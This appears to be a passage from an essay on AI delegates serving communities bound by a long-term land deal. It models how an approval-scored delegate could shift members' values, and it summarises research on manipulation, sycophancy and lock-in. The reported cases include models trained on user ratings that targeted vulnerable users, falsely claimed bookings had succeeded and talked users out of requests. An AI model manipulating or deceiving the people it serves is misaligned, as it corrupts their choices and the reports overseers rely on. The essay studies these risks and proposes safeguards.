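Inducements are probably the easiest to prove, because money and housing leave records. Greek courts had earlier convicted people for offering refugees favourable housing, or someone a scholarship, in return for converting. Those cases are much clearer than a skilful reading of scripture. The Balamand statement asked the churches to organise charity by common agreement. The Gardeners could similarly promise that nobody has to join them to get help.

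A complete ban on deception would require someone to decide which claims about forests or flourishing were true. A duty for recruiters to identify themselves would be easier to apply. Mrs Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let her visitors in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses. With such a rule, she could have decided for herself whether to let them in, and a court would not have had to assess her intellect.

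To limit automated campaigns, the communities could let AI systems answer questions about switching but not start conversations about it. An inspector could check the logs of each community's official systems to see who started each conversation, and surveys of members could help find unofficial systems. Suppose a campaign contacts 20 percent of members, and half of those people notice and would report it. A survey of 20 random members would then have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of finding at least one report. If the campaign contacts only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Surveys would therefore catch mass campaigns much more reliably than campaigns aimed at a few influential people.

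Finding a recruitment campaign doesn't show who ran it. The Builders could deny responsibility for a sympathetic group, as Moscow did with the Third International, or a Gardener faction could stage a campaign and blame the Builders to get out of the deal. The clause should cover groups that a community funds, and a neutral investigator should hear both sides before anyone can impose a penalty. The investigator would also need sources that remain usable after being disclosed as evidence, such as logs that both sides had agreed to keep.

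The guaranteed minimum suggested earlier for indexed shares would help here too, and it requires no surveillance. Suppose each community in the original contest is guaranteed 30 of the 100 units and they compete for the remaining 40. Each then spends 10 and nets 40, compared with a net of 25 in the full contest and 50 if both obeyed a ban on recruiting. The guarantee would therefore provide three-fifths of the benefit of a fully obeyed ban while still allowing anyone to try to change Ruth's mind.

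## Delegates that shape members' values to keep a deal acceptable

A ban on recruiting would stop the Gardeners from trying to influence Ruth, but it wouldn't stop the Builders' own delegate from doing so. The delegate asks members what they want, answers their questions about the deal and may also be the assistant they use for everything else. If the Builders judge the delegate by how much members approve of the deal, it can do well either by improving the terms or by changing what members value.

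Suppose that in year 60 the Builders rate the deal at 45 out of 100 on average, and their delegate has time for one project before the next survey. Renegotiating with the Gardeners would require effort and concessions worth 20 and raise the average by 10 points. Alternatively, the delegate could regularly mention in everyday conversations how destructive a fight would have been and how well the Builders live on 400 units. This messaging would require effort worth 2 and raise the average by 15 points. Because messaging requires less and raises approval more, a delegate that pursues current approval will choose it however much a point of approval is worth.

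The Builders could instead score the terms by the values that the signatories recorded, or by the ratings of a comparison group of randomly chosen members whom the delegate never contacts. Each score in the table is 3 times the points of approval, minus the project's cost. The table is based on the assumption that the new terms would have gained only 4 points from the signatories.

| Score based on | Renegotiating | Messaging | Delegate's choice |
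|---|---|---|---|
| Current approval | 10 | 43 | Messaging |
| Signatories' values | −8 | −2 | Neither |
| Comparison group that hears nothing | 10 | −2 | Renegotiating |
| Comparison group that picks up a third of the effect | 10 | 13 | Messaging |

Scoring by the signatories' values leaves the Builders with terms they dislike and can also give the delegate a reason to resume its messaging. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that members will vote for a change the signatories would have rated 30 points lower. If messaging cuts that chance to 10 percent, it saves 9 points on average, more than the 2 points lost by sending it. The delegate would then be persuading later members to keep the opinions of earlier generations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar "trust trap" in a model of a single user. An assistant that matches the user's past preferences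 earns trust, so the user relies on it more, and its growing influence keeps the user's preferences from changing.

The comparison group gives the best result in the table, but only if it hears nothing from the delegate. Its members have spouses and neighbours who talk to the delegate every day, and the last row shows that a little leakage is enough to make messaging worthwhile for the delegate again. This score also gives no credit for honest explanation. If many Builders wrongly believed that the Gardeners were secretly using some of their land, correcting the mistake would raise approval for a good reason, but the comparison group would never hear the correction.

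### A model in which the AI can change the person it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that these difficulties are general. In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, actions move the world from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function scores each move. Their model has a family of reward functions, *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. The same event can then receive different scores as the person changes, so the designer has to decide which θ's reward function to use.

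In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see any, and he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants the exposures to continue indefinitely and scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two exposures and positive after three.

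No policy is best by both standards, and we can't tell from the numbers which Bob to trust. The same numbers could also describe a child who hates piano lessons until she can play. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

By their definition, a system influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They then compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

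| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole history | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The evaluations the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still reward influence |
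| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their values develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
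| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

The Builders' current approval corresponds to real-time or final reward, depending on when they take the survey. The signatories' values correspond to initial reward, and the comparison group is meant to measure natural shifts.

Initial reward can give a system a reason to change people, although it seems not to. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a young man who wants to be a poet. A system that pursues this wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it. The first Gardeners could do the same to their successors by telling their delegate to get every member to live in the forest.

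Under Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, a policy passes only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. This would allow a therapy chatbot to change someone in ways that all their possible selves welcomed. But like the earlier rule against any possible loss to later members, it would block nearly every deal. ParetoUD also gets stricter as persuasion gets stronger. If a delegate could persuade a Gardener to care only about wild land, that possible Gardener's rating would count too, so the delegate could never trade any wild land for developed land.

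Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a person's average score after being influenced would be higher than the best average they could have without influence, a real-time system will influence them once it plans far enough ahead. Suppose a campaign annoys the Builders at first, so that their approval is 5 points lower in each of the first four years, but 2 points higher in every year after that. The gains make up for the losses by year 14. A delegate that plans five years ahead would not run the campaign, but one that plans sixty years ahead would. But a short horizon encourages the delegate to flatter people in ways that harm them later, much as clickbait raises a website's clicks today but loses its readers' trust.

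The analysis assumes that the designer already knows how people's values respond to the system. This makes Carroll and colleagues more pessimistic, because no definition works well even with that knowledge. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. This suggests that a community should list in the mandate the kinds of influence it will accept, instead of relying on the delegate's score to determine what is acceptable.

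### Systems that learn to change their users

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, provided some of the earliest evidence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and one trained for short-term engagement did so less. To estimate how tastes would have changed anyway, the researchers used a recommender that chose at random. On a measure that penalised departures from safe shifts such as these, the long-term system scored 35 percent worse than the short-term one, which scored 40 percent worse than a system trained to avoid such departures. That last gap is to be expected, because the researchers trained the third system to do well on the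 measure.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies something closer to the approval incentive. The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who talked to it. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had gone through.

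When only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to manipulate those users with it and behave properly with nearly everyone else. Among 550 Builders, 2 percent is 11 people. If a renewal vote stood at 270 for and 280 against, changing the minds of six opponents would be enough to win it.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. It stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking at all. A delegate that couldn't get better terms might similarly talk members out of asking for them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

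Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and told them how to respond, but a commercial case supports the basic mechanism. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had probably helped weaken the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update included several other changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show how good approval scores can lead an organisation to overrule people who have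 noticed a problem.

More recent models can change people's views without much obvious manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and compared its effect with that of one-sided information cards. In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Under both sets of instructions, the model beat the cards on three of four measures of belief and behaviour, with no significant difference between the two. An auditor who counted manipulative phrases in a delegate's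 messages could therefore badly misjudge how much the delegate was changing members.

An AI system may shift people's values without having a goal. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city their partner would rather not move to. Most participants first talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told these models not to recommend anything or promote any values. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written summary, those who talked to a model gave more priority to personal interests over social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. What participants thought of the model didn't predict how far they had moved, so the Builders can't use their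 trust in their delegate to judge whether it has influenced them.

Telling people only selected truths can also make them more certain. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule, and those who used a standard GPT model grew 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, if the system supplies examples that fit the user's guess, and the user treats them as a fair sample, the user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. A delegate that told the Builders only about towns that had thrived under the 400-unit limit could have the same effect without saying anything false.

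Nobody has run an experiment like this on a real community over decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods may reward AI models for manipulating users, but finds limited evidence on how much stronger the effects will become. Concern about delegates therefore rests on short experiments on people, together with simulations of what models learn from approval-based training.

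### When the delegate learns from the people it advises

A delegate might also distort members' beliefs by repeating them. Suppose it asks every Gardener whether the deal prevented a war, averages their answers and presents the result as its own assessment. The Gardeners take this as independent evidence and become more confident, and the delegate then learns from their more confident answers.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop. One AI adviser and *N* − 1 people estimate the same quantity. The people gather their own evidence but talk only to the adviser. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. If the product is above 1, the group becomes confident in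 a false answer because it recounts old evidence faster than new evidence arrives.

For 600 Gardeners and one delegate, the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1/600, which equal weights of only about 0.04 would reach. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give less weight to a summary of a large group than to a conversation with a few friends. The model also assumes that members never learn that the delegate is repeating their own views.

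They tested the idea with 100 simulated people, all run on the same small language model, who repeatedly consulted an authority that took its opinions from them. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can work in ordinary language. However, copies of one model with no outside evidence are much more likely to converge than 600 real people living beside forests.

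The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. Overall, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

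Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An update changes a model's abilities as well as its training data, so people may have started using it for different things. The study gives much more reason to look for the effect than to assume it exists. A community can still take a precaution that requires little effort: have its delegate report members' views separately from what it has learned elsewhere, and ask for each member's view before revealing anyone else's.

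### Coming to accept a deal

Members may also come to accept a deal without the delegate's help. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's preference shifts to fit what is possible. The fox doesn't notice the shift, which reduces his frustration. Elster distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning through experience. He uses it to question theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since a society can also satisfy them by getting people to give up on what they can't have.

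One way to tell learning from sour grapes is to see whether the preference lasts when the options change. Suppose two Builders both say that 400 units of land are plenty. One has lived in a dense town, found that she prefers it, and would still prefer it if the Gardeners offered another 100 units. The other would accept the extra land immediately. His contentment may be good for him, but it is poor evidence that the limit is fair.

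A sufficiently thorough campaign by the delegate could leave people who would permanently turn down the extra land, and this test couldn't distinguish them from the Builder who had learned from experience. An investigator would also have to know how they came to their view. Acceptance is much more suspect if the delegate chose what members heard because it would raise approval, hid the alternatives, or relied on members not knowing what it was doing. The investigator can ask whether members would still accept the deal after reading the full record of the delegate's messages and hearing what it had left out.

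Philosophers disagree about how suspicious to be of adaptive preferences when nobody has manipulated anyone. In a 2009 defence of such preferences, Donald Bruckner argues that many are rational and that what matters is how people themselves judge them. This seems right about how someone should live. A Builder who has made peace with the limit shouldn't have to resent it to prove that she is free. But if the Builders use her approval to decide whether to keep the limit for another sixty years, they need to know whether the limit produced that approval.

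Adaptive preferences can also affect the comparison group. Its members never hear from the delegate, but they live under the same 400-unit limit and can adapt their preferences to it. The group can therefore show the effect of the delegate's messages and still badly underestimate what people would want if they had a real choice.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to give negotiation and advice to separate systems. The negotiator would be accountable for the terms it obtained and would have no way to persuade members. The adviser would explain the deal and have no stake in whether members liked it. In the example at the start, the negotiator's only option would then be to renegotiate.

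The separation can't be complete, because a negotiator has to learn what members want. In the bargaining games described earlier, letting users speak freely only at the start preserved about half the benefit of involving them, so the Builders could let members instruct the negotiator once and then have human officials handle further questions. The adviser would also need monitoring, since Rahman and colleagues' models shifted people's priorities despite having no stake in the dilemmas. An adviser trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn to flatter members even if it gained nothing from the deal. A company that ran both systems could also quietly reconnect them.

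Disclosing a delegate's objective protects members less than it seems to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that definition, a delegate that announced its objective would no longer be manipulating members, but it might shape their values just as effectively. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it. If critics and auditors had access to the delegate's scoring rule and a record of its messages, with members' private details removed, they could look for patterns that no single member would see.

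Independent surveys can catch a large campaign if the delegate can't influence who runs them. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the surveyor compares 50 members of the comparison group with 50 others. The standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/50) = 5 points. A 15-point effect would stand out, but a 5-point effect would usually look like chance. As with recruitment campaigns, targeted manipulation is harder to catch. Moving 11 of the 550 Builders by 50 points each would change the average by only 1 point, so auditors should also check whether the delegate treats a few members very differently from the rest.

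*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and over time, compared with a baseline. For instance, a community could cap its delegate's effect at 10 points over twenty years. This is sensible because it permits some influence without requiring anyone to approve each instance. But the community couldn't enforce a cap of 2 or 3 points with surveys of this size, and a delegate could save its whole allowance for a close vote.

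A renewal vote protects members best if they hear from critics first. The community should pay the critics, give them the message records and let them reply to the delegate's case. The delegate should then say nothing about the deal for some time before the vote. The effect that Rahman and colleagues found disappeared within one session, but they cite another experiment in which the effects of five-minute chats designed to change moral judgments lasted two weeks. A silent period of several months would therefore be safer than one of a few days, though it wouldn't undo forty years of messaging.

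Critics of a deal also need other members who will listen to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one in which participants talked to an AI system every other day for three weeks. If a flattering delegate has the effect described in that title, members will find it less rewarding to argue with each other about the deal, and opposition may never form. The Builders could hold regular meetings without the delegate, so that critics don't have to build an audience from nothing a few months before each vote.

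The Gardeners could also fund critics of the deal, and might use that funding to manipulate members. The Builders should publish who pays each critic and give every recognised side the same access to members. They could also agree in advance on how to respond to worrying survey results. For example, if the comparison group rated the deal more than 10 points lower than everyone else, the delegate would have to stop its messages, and the Builders would postpone any renewal vote for a year.
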